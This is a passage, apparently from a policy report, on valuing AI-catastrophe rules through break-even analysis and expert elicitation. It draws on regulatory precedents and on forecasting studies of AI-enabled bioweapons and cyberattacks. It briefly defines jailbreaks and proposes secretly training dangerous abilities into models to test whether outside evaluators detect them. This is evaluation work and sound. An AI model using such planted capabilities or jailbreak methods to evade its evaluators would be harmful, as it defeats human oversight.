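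An agency can also decline to convert severe harm into money. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, compares ways of slowing AI development and reports the risk of catastrophe and the loss to customers separately. In one scenario, based on the judgments of a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, doing safety research first lowers the risk from 75 percent to 8 percent, and customers lose 13 percent of the value of five years of AI services. Few people would need a value of a statistical life to choose between those outcomes, but they would need one, or a substitute, if the risk fell only from 0.75 percent to 0.74 percent for the same loss.

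## Break-even analysis

An agency may be able to estimate what a rule costs and how much damage a disaster would do, but not how likely the disaster is. In that case it can use break-even analysis to find the smallest reduction in risk, or the smallest value of an unmeasured benefit, at which the rule's benefits equal its costs. The agency then judges whether the rule could plausibly reach that threshold.

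### Thresholds for the example rule

A rule against one kind of disaster pays for itself if

(reduction in yearly probability) × (loss) ≥ yearly cost

Dividing the cost by the loss gives the threshold. For the example rule, which costs $500 million a year, the thresholds are:

| Deaths in the disaster | Loss | Reduction needed in the yearly probability |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $130 billion | 1 in 260 |
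| 1 million | $13 trillion | 1 in 26,000 |
| 1 billion | $13 quadrillion | 1 in 26 million |

If preventing a death is valued at $13 million, a rule that costs $500 million a year has to prevent an average of 38 or 39 deaths a year to break even. That average is the same in every row, however many people a single disaster would kill.

The thresholds are reductions in risk, and a rule cannot remove more risk than there is. If p is the yearly probability of the disaster without the rule, and e is the share of it that the rule removes, the rule pays when e × p × loss is at least as large as the cost. A rule that removes only a tenth of the risk therefore needs an underlying risk ten times the threshold. This table shows how high the risk must be to begin with:

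| Deaths | Rule removes all the risk | Half | A tenth | A hundredth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 in 260 | 1 in 130 | 1 in 26 | 1 in 2.6 |
| 1 million | 1 in 26,000 | 1 in 13,000 | 1 in 2,600 | 1 in 260 |
| 1 billion | 1 in 26 million | 1 in 13 million | 1 in 2.6 million | 1 in 260,000 |

A tenth is not an especially pessimistic guess. Suppose that half of all possible disasters would start with a model the rule covers, that outside testers would notice the danger in 40 percent of those models, and that the developer's fix would work half the time. The rule would then prevent 10 percent of disasters. These shares are invented, like the other figures in the example, but any real rule will depend on a similar chain of steps, each of which lowers the share of disasters it prevents.

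The threshold also depends on the cost estimate and on whose deaths are counted. If the testers never delay a release, the rule costs $250 million and the threshold for the smallest disaster falls to 1 in 520. With two-month delays, the rule costs $1.25 billion and the threshold rises to 1 in 104. Counting only American deaths would raise the threshold for the largest disaster from 1 in 26 million to about 1 in 1.1 million. The choice of disaster has a much larger effect, moving the threshold by a factor of 100,000.

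An agency can solve the same formula for whichever number it lacks. If it believed a disaster with a million deaths had a 1-in-1,000 chance each year, the expected loss would be $13 billion a year, and the rule would have to remove about 4 percent of it to break even. If it gave the 10,000-death disaster the same probability, the expected loss would be $130 million a year. A rule costing $500 million could not pay for itself by preventing that disaster alone, even if it worked perfectly.

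### How agencies use the method

Managers use break-even analysis to work out how many units a factory must sell to cover its costs. Regulators adapted it to benefits they could not measure. OMB's 2003 Circular A-4 calls it "threshold analysis" and recommends it when unmeasured effects are likely to be important. The circular tells agencies to ask how small the unmeasured benefits could be before the rule's net benefit fell to zero.

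Break-even analysis suited the security rules that followed the attacks of September 11, 2001, because the chance of another attack depended on people who were trying to get around the rules. *Using Probabilistic Terrorism Risk Modeling for Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2008), by Henry Willis and Tom LaTourrette, examined a rule requiring travelers who entered the United States by land from Canada or Mexico to show a passport or similar document. They used a commercial risk model built for insurers, which gave an expected loss from terrorism of $2.7 billion to $5.2 billion a year, depending on the value assigned to deaths and injuries. The rule would break even if it reduced that loss by 7 to 13 percent. If the true risk was half as large, the rule would have to reduce it by 14 to 26 percent.

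Officials still had to judge whether checking documents at the border would prevent something like a tenth of all losses from terrorism. The analysis identified that question but didn't help them answer it. It also showed that its result depended heavily on a model of terrorists' behavior that nobody could test against many actual attacks.

A break-even threshold can also be a dollar value. In 2010, the Justice Department required more space in single-user toilet rooms so that people in wheelchairs could use them without help. For rooms with doors that open outward, the measured costs exceeded the measured benefits by about $33 million a year. The department expected about 677 million visits a year, so the requirement would break even if users valued the extra safety and independence at just under 5 cents a visit. For rooms with doors that open inward, where the department expected far fewer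 visits, users would have to value these benefits at about $2.20 a visit.

In 2014, the Department of Transportation required rear-view cameras in new vehicles. *The Limits of Quantification* (Sunstein, 2014) begins with this case and reprints part of the department's analysis. The department expected the rule to cost $546 million to $620 million and to bring measured benefits of $265 million to $396 million, which Sunstein reads as a shortfall of at least $200 million on most reasonable assumptions. The department went ahead because of benefits it had not measured. Many of the people hit by reversing vehicles are very young children, and in some cases the driver is the child's own parent. Cameras also make parking easier.

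Americans were buying about 16 million new cars and light trucks a year at the time, so a $200 million shortfall comes to about $12.50 per vehicle. Most people can decide whether easier parking and a lower chance of running over a child are worth $12.50 to them, just as they can decide whether privacy in a toilet is worth 5 cents. Break-even analysis turned the camera and toilet questions into familiar ones, but it leaves the AI question about as unfamiliar as before, because few people have any sense of whether outside testing lowers the chance of a million deaths by 1 in 26,000.

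### Sunstein's case for bounds

Sunstein distinguishes several reasons why regulators might not put a number on a benefit. They may lack the facts, they may think that willingness to pay is the wrong basis for a policy, or they may believe that a benefit such as dignity has no equivalent in money. He is mainly concerned with missing facts, which are also the main difficulty with AI disasters. He treats the lack of knowledge as a matter of degree, since even an agency's confident estimates usually have a range of uncertainty.

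Sunstein thinks break-even analysis helps most when an agency can give a lower or upper bound for the benefits. The agency can go ahead if the lower bound exceeds the cost, even without knowing the exact benefit, and should stop if the upper bound is below the cost. An agency with no bounds can look for a comparison with something that already has a value. For example, the value of a statistical life (VSL) could serve as an upper limit on the value of preventing a nonfatal injury. If there is no useful comparison, the agency should say what information is missing and state the conditions under which the benefits would justify the costs, which Sunstein calls "conditional justification." He concedes that in rare cases regulators may simply have to pick.

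The record of AI disasters puts almost no useful bounds on the benefit of the example rule. Four years without a catastrophe rule out only yearly probabilities above about 53 percent, and the rule might prevent nothing, because the testers might miss everything. For the 10,000-death disaster, the benefit could therefore be anywhere from zero to $69 billion a year, a range that includes the rule's $500 million cost.

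Smaller harms provide better bounds because they happen often enough to measure. Suppose an agency could show that better security would prevent at least $400 million a year in ordinary theft and fraud. Reducing the risk of disaster would then have to justify only the remaining $100 million of annual cost, and the thresholds would fall to 1 in 1,300, 1 in 130,000 and 1 in 130 million. Similarly, measured benefits covered much of the cost of the rear-camera rule, and officials had to make a judgment only about the rest.

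Without such evidence, the agency can justify the example rule only conditionally. It could write that the rule is worth its cost if it lowers the yearly chance of a million-death disaster by at least 1 in 26,000, and add that nobody has measured how often outside tests catch a dangerous model. This wouldn't settle whether to adopt the rule, but critics could challenge a specific claim, and the agency could revisit it when better evidence arrives.

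### Farber's "uneasy case"

In *Breaking Bad?*, a reply to Sunstein, Farber (2014) agrees that break-even analysis can be useful and that agencies already use it widely. But OMB recommends it as one aid among several, while Sunstein, as Farber reads him, wants it to settle nearly every case in which agencies cannot fully quantify costs and benefits. Farber argues that OMB should apply its own standard to such a requirement by asking what the requirement would do in practice and how it compares with the alternatives.

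Farber doubts that agencies can find reliable bounds. He admits that a range is easier to give than a single figure. But agencies turn to break-even analysis when they know too little to give a single figure, and the same ignorance makes their upper and lower limits unreliable. They may set the upper limit too low, leaving out harms that are unlikely but very large. His examples of what officials failed to anticipate include the use of passenger jets as weapons, a tsunami that led to nuclear meltdowns, and the difficulty poor residents would have leaving New Orleans before a hurricane.

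An agency that counts unlikely, extreme outcomes can still go wrong by asking whether the benefit will more likely than not exceed the threshold. Suppose a rule costs $500 million a year and has a 90 percent chance of preventing $100 million of harm a year and a 10 percent chance of preventing $10 billion. The rule would fail that test because its costs will probably exceed its benefits, yet its expected benefit is $1.09 billion a year, more than twice its cost. This mistake could reverse the decision on a rule meant to prevent AI disasters, because most of the benefit may come from preventing outcomes that most experts think will not happen.

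Farber expects psychological biases to make things worse. People tend to be optimistic, to give too little weight to future losses, and to risk a large uncertain loss rather than accept a smaller certain one. Groups often suppress dissent. Officials who have approved similar projects for years without an accident come to treat the risk as zero, and OIRA's staff, who spend much of their time restraining agencies, may share these habits. Most of the biases on Farber's list would make a government do too little about rare disasters. Confirmation bias could work either way, since both supporters and opponents of an AI rule can find bounds that favor their position.

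Farber also questions the values that agencies borrow. In its analysis of standards against sexual abuse in prisons, the Justice Department valued preventing the forcible rape of an adult prisoner at either $310,000 or $480,000. Farber calculates that these figures imply someone would take a job with an extra 1-in-100 yearly chance of being raped for about $4,000 more in pay, which he sees no particular reason to believe.

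Still, the doubtful value made little difference for the prison standards. The department expected them to cost about $470 million a year, so they would break even by preventing about 1,500 such rapes a year at the lower value, or about 1,000 at the higher. It estimated that more than 200,000 people a year were suffering some form of sexual abuse in custody. Much of that abuse was less serious than rape, but the total was far above either threshold. But when a threshold lies inside the plausible range, as it does for the example rule, errors in the borrowed values and bounds can determine the result.

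Farber thinks formal decision theory would sometimes be better than break-even analysis because it is more rigorous. In other cases he prefers a frank description in words, guidance from the statute, or the judgment of politicians who answer to voters. He does not decide between these alternatives, and he presents his observations as preliminary because he had not studied how agencies carried out the analyses in Sunstein's appendix. Many of the biases he describes would distort the alternatives too, but his warning that a simple formula can give officials too much confidence in a subjective guess applies particularly to break-even analysis.

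### Revesz on measuring the benefit instead

Richard Revesz, a law professor who later ran OIRA under President Biden, argues in *Quantifying Regulatory Benefits* (2014) that break-even analysis is useful but tells an agency far less than measuring the benefit would. It gives structure to a judgment about an unmeasured benefit, which can help in court because judges dislike it when an agency uses such a benefit to justify a rule regardless of its costs.

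Revesz also objects to the word "unquantifiable," because he thinks nobody has quantified these benefits yet. People once thought it impossible to put a number on preventing a death or on the damage from a ton of carbon dioxide, but agencies now have figures for both. Government funding helped produce those figures, so Revesz welcomes break-even analysis only if it does not draw attention and money away from such research.

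Economists had plenty of data for both of his examples, such as wages for the VSL and weather and harvests for climate damage. No research budget can produce comparable data for AI catastrophes. An agency could collect data on near misses, on thefts of model weights (the files that contain a trained model) and on how often tests find known dangers. These would narrow the estimate of the rule's effectiveness more than the estimate of the underlying risk. They would still be worth paying for, because a rule that removed half the risk instead of a hundredth would break even at an underlying risk 50 times lower.

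### RAND's two applications to AI

RAND, an American research organization, has applied this reasoning to AI twice. In October 2025 it published *Valuing and Assessing Prevention and Preparedness for Potential Artificial Intelligence Disasters*, in which Brian Jackson and David Frelinger look at ways to prevent AI disasters, limit the damage or respond afterwards. They consider "what must be true", in the words of RAND's summary, for the benefits of these measures to justify the costs.

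Jackson and Frelinger based their scenarios on past cyber incidents, accidents and natural disasters. As Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, describes them, the plausible costs range from millions of dollars to billions or more. Even the largest of these incidents would fall well short of a national or global catastrophe. At that scale, the example rule would have to prevent incidents that people would actually notice:

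| Loss per incident | Incidents the example rule must prevent |
|---|---|
| $10 million | 50 a year |
| $100 million | 5 a year |
| $1 billion | 1 every 2 years |
| $10 billion | 1 every 20 years |

The faulty software update from the security company CrowdStrike in July 2024 illustrates the scale of the larger losses in the table. The update, which did not involve AI, crashed millions of computers and, by one estimate, cost the largest American companies $5.4 billion. The example rule would pay for itself if it prevented one AI incident of that size every 11 years.

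An agency could check claims like these within a few years, which it cannot do for a disaster with a million deaths. It could also add up the smaller incidents. Jackson expects many of them, drawing on the sociologist Charles Perrow's idea of "normal accidents." Perrow argued that when a system's many parts interact in unforeseen ways and have little slack between them, some accidents will happen however good the safety devices are. Jackson thinks AI agents will worsen both conditions, because people are putting them into already complex systems and the agents act quickly.

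If some accidents are inevitable, measures that limit the damage may be a better buy than measures that prevent it. Their break-even formula is slightly different, because the probability stays the same and the loss shrinks:

(yearly probability) × (reduction in loss) ≥ yearly cost

Suppose there is a 1-in-100 chance each year of an AI failure that costs $10 billion, and an emergency plan costs $50 million a year. The expected loss is $100 million a year, so the plan breaks even if it cuts the damage in half. People who run power grids and payment systems have experience with backups and manual controls, so they may be able to judge that claim better than anyone can judge whether a safety test would prevent the failure.

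RAND's other study, *Reality Checking a Major National R&D Investment in AI Trustworthiness, Safety, and Security* (March 2026), concerns a national investment in research, not a rule. According to the summary on the debate site Society Speaks, RAND's researchers used break-even analysis to examine whether a major investment could be justified under various plausible assumptions about AI's risks, benefits and costs.

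As an illustration, suppose the investment is $10 billion. Ignoring discounting, it breaks even if the research lowers the chance of a 10,000-death disaster by 1 in 13, of a million-death disaster by 1 in 1,300, or of a billion-death disaster by 1 in 1.3 million. These reductions are totals over all the years in which the research helps. If it helps for 20 years, the cost is $500 million a year, and the yearly thresholds are the same as for the example rule.

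But research reaches those thresholds only if it succeeds and developers use the results. If there were a 1-in-4 chance of finding a useful method, and developers applied it to half of the risky models, the method would have to work eight times as well on those models as it would if success and full adoption were certain. A rule can require developers to act, but it also imposes compliance work and delay, which research mostly does not. More trustworthy AI might also sell better, and that gain would count toward the $10 billion even if no disaster was likely. A favorable result for research spending is therefore weak support for a testing mandate with the same yearly cost.

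### Errors in both directions

Almost any rule passes a break-even test if the assumed loss is large enough, as in Pascal's mugging. Even a rule costing $50 billion a year, a hundred times as much as the example rule, would need to lower the yearly chance of a billion deaths by only 1 in 260,000. To keep agencies from picking a disaster to suit the rule, the government could fix a set of disasters and losses in advance and require agencies to use it for every AI rule. The federal government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster to Estimate Its Costs* (Carpenter, 2026) proposes that it run the same exercise for the most severe AI risks, which could supply such a set.

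Agencies should also apply the test to each addition to a rule, since a cheap and effective core can let the whole rule pass even if some expensive additions would fail on their own. If a stricter version of the example rule cost $1.5 billion a year, the extra $1 billion would have to lower the chance of a million-death disaster by a further 1 in 13,000. The agency would have to defend that figure separately from its estimate for the basic version.

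Several agencies may also claim credit for preventing the same disaster. Suppose a disaster that would kill a million people has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year, and ten agencies each propose a $500 million rule against it. Each agency says its rule surely lowers the yearly probability by 1 in 26,000. Together they claim a reduction of 1 in 2,600, nearly four times the actual risk.

The problem can arise with only two rules. Suppose a testing rule and a security rule each cost $500 million a year, and either alone would remove half of this risk, a benefit of $650 million a year. Each passes on its own. But if each halves whatever risk the other leaves, together they remove three-quarters of it, which is worth $975 million, less than their combined cost of $1 billion. OIRA could keep a common account of each AI risk and measure every new rule's benefits against the risk left by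 existing rules and voluntary commitments. Some measures work only in combination, and the agency should judge those as a package. For example, testing a model does little good if thieves can take it before the test is over.

A simple break-even calculation also leaves out risks that the rule creates. The example rule gives outside testers access to models before their release, and a careless or dishonest tester could leak one. Suppose testing and security lower the yearly chance of a million-death disaster by 1 in 13,000, which is worth $1 billion, but the testers' access raises it by 1 in 20,000, which costs $650 million. The remaining benefit of $350 million is less than the compliance costs, so the rule fails. The agency should subtract the added risk before comparing benefits with costs. If it cannot estimate that risk, it can calculate the largest increase at which the rule would still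 break even, which in this case is 1 in 26,000 per year.

The threshold depends only on the rule's cost and the assumed loss, so a rule that did nothing to lower the risk would have the same threshold if it cost the same. Readers can easily mistake a small threshold, such as "the rule needs to lower the risk by only 1 in 26 million," for evidence that the rule works. An agency can help prevent this by publishing evidence of effectiveness next to the threshold, with each step from the rule to the avoided harm set out separately. To measure the testing step, it could have researchers secretly train dangerous abilities into some models and count how many the outside testers find. If they found 4 out of 10, the agency would have some basis for the 40 percent in the chain above, although planted dangers may be easier to find than ones that arise by themselves.

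Assuming a modest loss has the opposite effect and can make a good rule fail. In *Terror, Security, and Money* (2011), John Mueller and Mark Stewart tested the roughly $75 billion a year that the United States had added to its spending on domestic security after 2001. They assumed that a successful attack like the failed 2010 car bombing in Times Square would do about $100 million of damage. If that were the typical attack, the spending would have to prevent 1,667 successful attacks a year, more than four a day, to break even. If each attack did $200 billion of damage instead, the spending would break even by preventing fewer than one a year. Critics could make an AI rule fail in the same way by treating a $1 billion accident as the typical case and leaving out everything larger.

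The best protection against this is to use a range of losses instead of one typical disaster. With the heavy-tailed losses calculated earlier, the example rule would have to remove 56 percent of the expected loss to break even if the analyst stopped counting at 10,000 deaths, 33 percent if the limit was a million and 21 percent if it was a billion. A rule that removed a quarter of the risk at every size would break even only with the highest limit, so an agency that published just one of these results would hide how much its conclusion depends on the limit it chose.

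## Expert elicitation

An agency that has calculated a break-even threshold still has to judge whether its rule will reduce the risk enough to meet it. In an expert elicitation, specialists follow a fixed procedure to estimate the probabilities, and the agency combines their estimates for use in its cost-benefit analysis. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses this method to estimate the risks of power plants. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) cites this use as a precedent for AI.

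### The procedure

An agency running a formal elicitation goes through roughly these steps:

1. It chooses the experts. A panel on the example rule would need people who test models, security engineers, biologists and probably some good forecasters with no stake in AI. They should not all hold the same view.
2. It writes questions that somebody could later settle.
3. It trains the experts on practice questions. Most people give ranges that are far too narrow until they see how often the truth falls outside.
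4. It asks for a range as well as a best guess.
5. It combines the answers, using a formula it chose before seeing them.

The questions are hard to write. Nobody could settle "Will AI cause a catastrophe?", for example, without first agreeing on what counts as a catastrophe and what counts as causing one. In *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, Abaluck (2026) says a question must specify the condition, the outcome and its severity, the deadline, the place, and the model's causal role. In Abaluck's example, the condition is that OpenAI releases a model called GPT-7 before June 1, 2028, without stronger biological safeguards. Forecasters give the probability that an AI-assisted biological incident kills at least a million people, anywhere in the world, by June 1, 2029, with access to GPT-7 as a substantial cause.

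To value a rule, an agency needs two such probabilities, one with the rule and one without, and calculates the benefit from the difference. Experts can easily misread the questions. Those who expect a government to adopt the rule only after a frightening accident may picture a more dangerous world when they estimate the probability with the rule, which makes the rule seem to raise the risk. The agency has to tell them to hold everything else constant.

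Several AI studies have used the IDEA protocol ("Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate") to elicit ranges from experts. Each expert gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies between the two limits. Researchers use the protocol to reduce overconfidence, according to *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025).

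### Cooke's classical model

Some experts are better than others at judging how much they know. In 1991 the mathematician Roger Cooke published a method for giving those experts more weight, called the classical model. Along with the real questions, each expert answers test questions whose answers the analyst knows and the expert does not. For each question, the expert states a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile, which divide the possible answers into four intervals.

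If an expert is well calibrated, the true answers will fall into those intervals 5, 45, 45 and 5 percent of the time. Call these expected shares pᵢ and the observed shares sᵢ. The analyst measures the gap between them as

I = sum over the four intervals of sᵢ × ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

and, with N test questions, compares 2N × I with a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. Here are two invented experts with ten test questions each:

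| | True answers in the four intervals | 2N × I | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| Expert B | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 15.0 | 0.002 |

Expert B claimed 90 percent confidence, but the true value was outside B's range six times out of ten. To weight each expert, the analyst multiplies the calibration score by an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges, and gives no weight to anyone whose calibration falls below a cutoff. One expert's information score is usually only a few times another's, but A's calibration score is more than 400 times B's, so B will have almost no influence, regardless of B's publications.

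The test questions have to resemble the real ones, and experts must not be able to look up the answers. For AI, an agency could ask about unpublished results of laboratory trials or security tests. It cannot ask about earlier AI catastrophes, so it has to assume that people who judge small, recent events well also judge enormous, unprecedented ones well. Later evidence on forecasters gives some reason to doubt this assumption.

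### The Delphi method

Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer described the Delphi method in 1963. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) lists the method's core principles as repeated rounds, anonymous feedback and controlled interaction. Experts answer privately, a coordinator circulates their answers and reasons without names, and the experts answer again. They may do this two or three times.

Anonymity keeps a famous professor from settling the question by speaking first, and the exchange of reasons can bring out a fact that only one person knew. But experts may also move toward the middle just because they are uncomfortable giving an outlying estimate. The numbers alone therefore can't show whether a narrower spread in the last round means that the panel has learned something or that it has tired of arguing. For this reason, the IDEA protocol allows open discussion but doesn't require consensus. The analyst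 uses a formula to combine the experts' final estimates, including any that still disagree.

### Combining the answers

When experts disagree about a rare event, the choice of formula for combining their estimates can change whether a rule's estimated benefits exceed its costs, though it matters little when they roughly agree.

Suppose five experts estimate the yearly probability of the example's million-death disaster without the rule. They answer 1 in 20, 1 in 1,000, 1 in 10,000, 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1 million. An analyst could take the arithmetic mean or the median, or convert each probability p into odds, p / (1 − p), multiply the five odds together, take the fifth root and convert the result back. That last figure is the geometric mean of odds. If the example rule removed a tenth of the risk, these would be its benefits:

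| Method | Yearly probability | Yearly benefit of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 1 in 98 | $13.3 billion |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1 in 7,200 | $181 million |
| Median | 1 in 10,000 | $130 million |

If the rule costs $500 million a year, it passes easily under the arithmetic mean and fails under the other two, although the experts' answers are the same.

The arithmetic mean is the most defensible choice for a cost-benefit analysis because it gives the average of the five expected losses, which is the expected loss if the agency considers each expert equally likely to be right. But nearly all of the mean comes from one expert's answer of 1 in 20. Without that answer, it falls 37-fold, to 1 in 3,600. Errors in tiny probabilities are also lopsided, since a careless answer can be far too high but never below zero. The geometric mean of odds is steadier because it treats a tenfold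 overestimate and a tenfold underestimate alike, but a single answer of zero would make it zero. The median is the least sensitive to extreme answers, so the size of the pessimist's estimate has no effect on it, even if the pessimist is the only one who has seen the relevant evidence.

An agency in this position should publish all five answers and ask the expert who said 1 in 20 to explain that estimate. If the expert can point to something the others missed, they can revise their answers. If not, the agency has a reason to give the estimate less weight, and critics can see that reason.

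### EPA's experts on fine particles

American regulators have used expert elicitation before. OMB's 2003 Circular A-4 requires a formal quantitative analysis of uncertainty for rules with annual economic effects of $1 billion or more, and lists expert judgment, including Delphi methods, as one approach. The example rule costs half that amount, but its benefits also count toward the threshold, so an agency might need expert elicitation to estimate them and determine whether the requirement applies.

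The best-known precedent concerns fine particles, the tiny specks of soot and other matter in polluted air. Preventing deaths from them accounts for most of the measured benefits of many air rules, so in the mid-2000s the US Environmental Protection Agency commissioned interviews with 12 leading researchers. The interviewers asked by what percentage yearly deaths among American adults would fall if the long-term concentration of particles fell by one microgram per cubic meter, and how likely it was that particles cause these deaths. Ten of the 12 put the probability that they do at 90 percent or higher, and the other two said 70 and 35 percent.

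In its 2006 analysis of a tighter daily limit, EPA calculated the benefits separately for each expert. The estimates ranged from about $9 billion to $76 billion a year, and even the lowest exceeded the roughly $5.4 billion the limit would cost.

EPA's experts were interpreting the same large studies, which had followed hundreds of thousands of people for years, and their estimates differed by a factor of about eight. Forecasters of AI disasters have no such studies, and their estimates can differ by a factor of hundreds. A rule's benefits may therefore exceed its cost under some of those estimates and fall short under others.

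### AI and man-made epidemics

The AI elicitation closest to what a regulator needs dates from 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports the views of 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, meaning generalists with a record of accurate predictions. They estimated the risk that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, first without conditions and then under various assumptions about AI. These were the median specialist's answers:

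| Assumption | Yearly risk |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but with safeguards | 0.4% |

Under the combined safeguards, developers would keep their most capable models proprietary and protect them against jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's restrictions). Major economies would also require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

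Most participants did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. Taken literally, the conditional forecasts meant that experts should then have raised their estimate for 2028 to about 1.5 percent. A later survey suggests they didn't. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, put a similar question to 77 people after August 2025, and the median was again 0.3 percent. The comparison is loose because the panel was different and the new question also covered outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage. Still, the result suggests that people may react less strongly to an event than they predicted.

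Parry and colleagues could also check some of their panel's forecasts. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, gave 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory to carry out three tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. All of them had the internet, and a randomly chosen group also had AI models, some with their biological safeguards removed. Before the results came in, forecasters predicted the share of each group that would finish all three tasks:

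| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists knew the most about the work, and their estimates were the furthest off, but 17 people are too small a group to support firm conclusions about virologists in general. AI made no statistically significant difference in the trial. This is weak evidence about today's models, because the trial used models from summer 2025.

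Of the 65 people who answered a second survey after seeing the result, 26 lowered their estimate of the epidemic risk, 30 did not change it and 9 raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. When asked to imagine a later trial in which 25 percent succeeded with AI and 5 percent without, they put the risk at 0.7 percent. Both changes are in a sensible direction, which suggests that a laboratory trial can inform a forecast of a much larger event such as an epidemic.

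### The example rule with elicited probabilities

At $13 million a death, an epidemic that kills 100,000 people is a loss of $1.3 trillion. If a measure lowered its yearly probability from 1.25 to 0.4 percent, the expected benefit would be

(0.0125 − 0.004) × $1.3 trillion ≈ $11 billion a year

or about 22 times what the example rule costs. An agency could not claim this benefit for the rule, because the experts judged different safeguards. The example rule requires outside testing and better security, and does nothing about DNA orders or openly released models. Its $500 million also leaves out what those other measures would cost.

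The $11 billion is also conditional on AI having already enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. If the agency thinks there is a 50 percent chance of that, and that the example rule would achieve a tenth of the reduction the experts expected from the full set of safeguards, the benefit is about $550 million a year, barely more than the cost. If the chance is 40 percent, the benefit is $440 million, which is less than the cost when only this harm is counted.

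The difference between the two medians may not equal the reduction that the median expert expects, because the median answers may come from different experts. An agency planning its own elicitation should calculate the reduction for each expert before combining the results. However, 100,000 deaths is the smallest epidemic that counts, and a typical one might kill many more.

The spread of opinion matters more than any of this. In the survey by Parry and colleagues, the middle half of answers ran from 0.005 percent to 1 percent, a factor of 200. At the lower figure, the expected loss from a 100,000-death epidemic is only $65 million a year, so a $500 million rule could not pay for itself by preventing the epidemic, even if it worked perfectly. At the upper figure, the expected loss is $13 billion a year, and the rule would need to prevent about 4 percent of that to break even.

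### From test scores to cyberattacks

Developers and institutes already test models for dangerous abilities, but test scores don't measure the probability of harm. SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, has tried to estimate that probability from the scores by asking experts.

Its pilot study used Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, each with a record of how long the fastest human team took to solve it. Experts were told that a criminal group had a 25 percent chance of creating malware without AI. They then estimated the chance if the group had a model that could solve a given puzzle but nothing harder. Their estimates were 30 to 35 percent with the models of the time and 40 to 65 percent with a model that could solve the hardest puzzles.

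Only seven experts answered everything, and Murray and colleagues dropped two who had misunderstood the question. The other five worked in two separate groups. For a puzzle that took people about four hours, the three experts in one group began at 55, 40 and 60 percent and ended at 60, 55 and 60 after discussion. The two in the other group began at 35 and 32 percent and both ended at 33. The first group concluded that many criminals lack technical skill and that a model able to solve the puzzle would supply it. The second concluded that real attacks are messier than puzzles. Discussion brought the members of each group closer together but widened the gap between the groups' averages from about 18 percentage points to about 25. With a single group, the researchers would have seen agreement without knowing that it depended on who took part.

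Participants also said that seeing the puzzles in order of difficulty pushed them to raise their estimate each time. Showing the puzzles in random order would easily fix this.

The follow-up covers nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing to espionage by states. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, calculate the yearly damage from each as

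attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The factors multiply, so if AI raised each of the four by half, the damage would be about five times as large. A regulator could use the breakdown to identify which factor a rule changes. Better security at developers, for example, might reduce the number of attackers with access to a dangerous model without changing the damage per attack.

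The researchers invited 43 cybersecurity experts to estimate the effect of AI on one kind of ransomware attack, and nine accepted. Each had to give about 50 estimates, with reasons, twice. They agreed much more on probabilities than on quantities with no upper limit, such as the number of attackers. A few very high possibilities skewed the estimates of total damage so much that the mean lay above the middle half of the distribution.

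Experts who know how uncertain they are should give wider ranges when their estimates are far from everyone else's. Some did and others did not, with correlations from 0.08 to 0.8 between an expert's distance from the group and the width of their range. One expert's estimate with AI was only a third of their estimate without it, apparently because they overlooked the baseline.

For the other eight kinds of attack, the researchers used a language model that played five invented experts. On the ransomware question, which had both human and model estimates, the model's probabilities were within 6 percent of the human ones on average, but its quantities were up to 70 percent lower. Its estimates were also less uncertain. In seven of the nine risk models, AI as it stood in late 2025 raised the expected damage. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions yet, and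 publish them so that other experts can say which ones they think are wrong. An agency could also use the method to invite objections to individual factors, which are easier to answer than a rejection of the total.

### Forecasts of global catastrophe

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran an Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and specialists debated for months and earned rewards for persuading each other. The median AI specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at about 3 percent, the median superforecaster put it at about 0.4 percent, and the debate hardly narrowed the gap. *The Extinction Tournament* observes that participants disagreed only about things that had never happened before, such as nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI catastrophe.

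The tournament now matters mostly because some of its shorter-term forecasts can be checked. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reviews 38 questions with known answers. On four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had assigned an average probability of 9.7 percent to the outcomes that occurred, and specialists had assigned 24.6 percent. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, and superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance of that happening by then.

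The same forecasters were too optimistic about green technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was, and they expected far more machines to be removing carbon dioxide from the air. An agency therefore can't correct for their errors by assuming that forecasters always underestimate technological progress.

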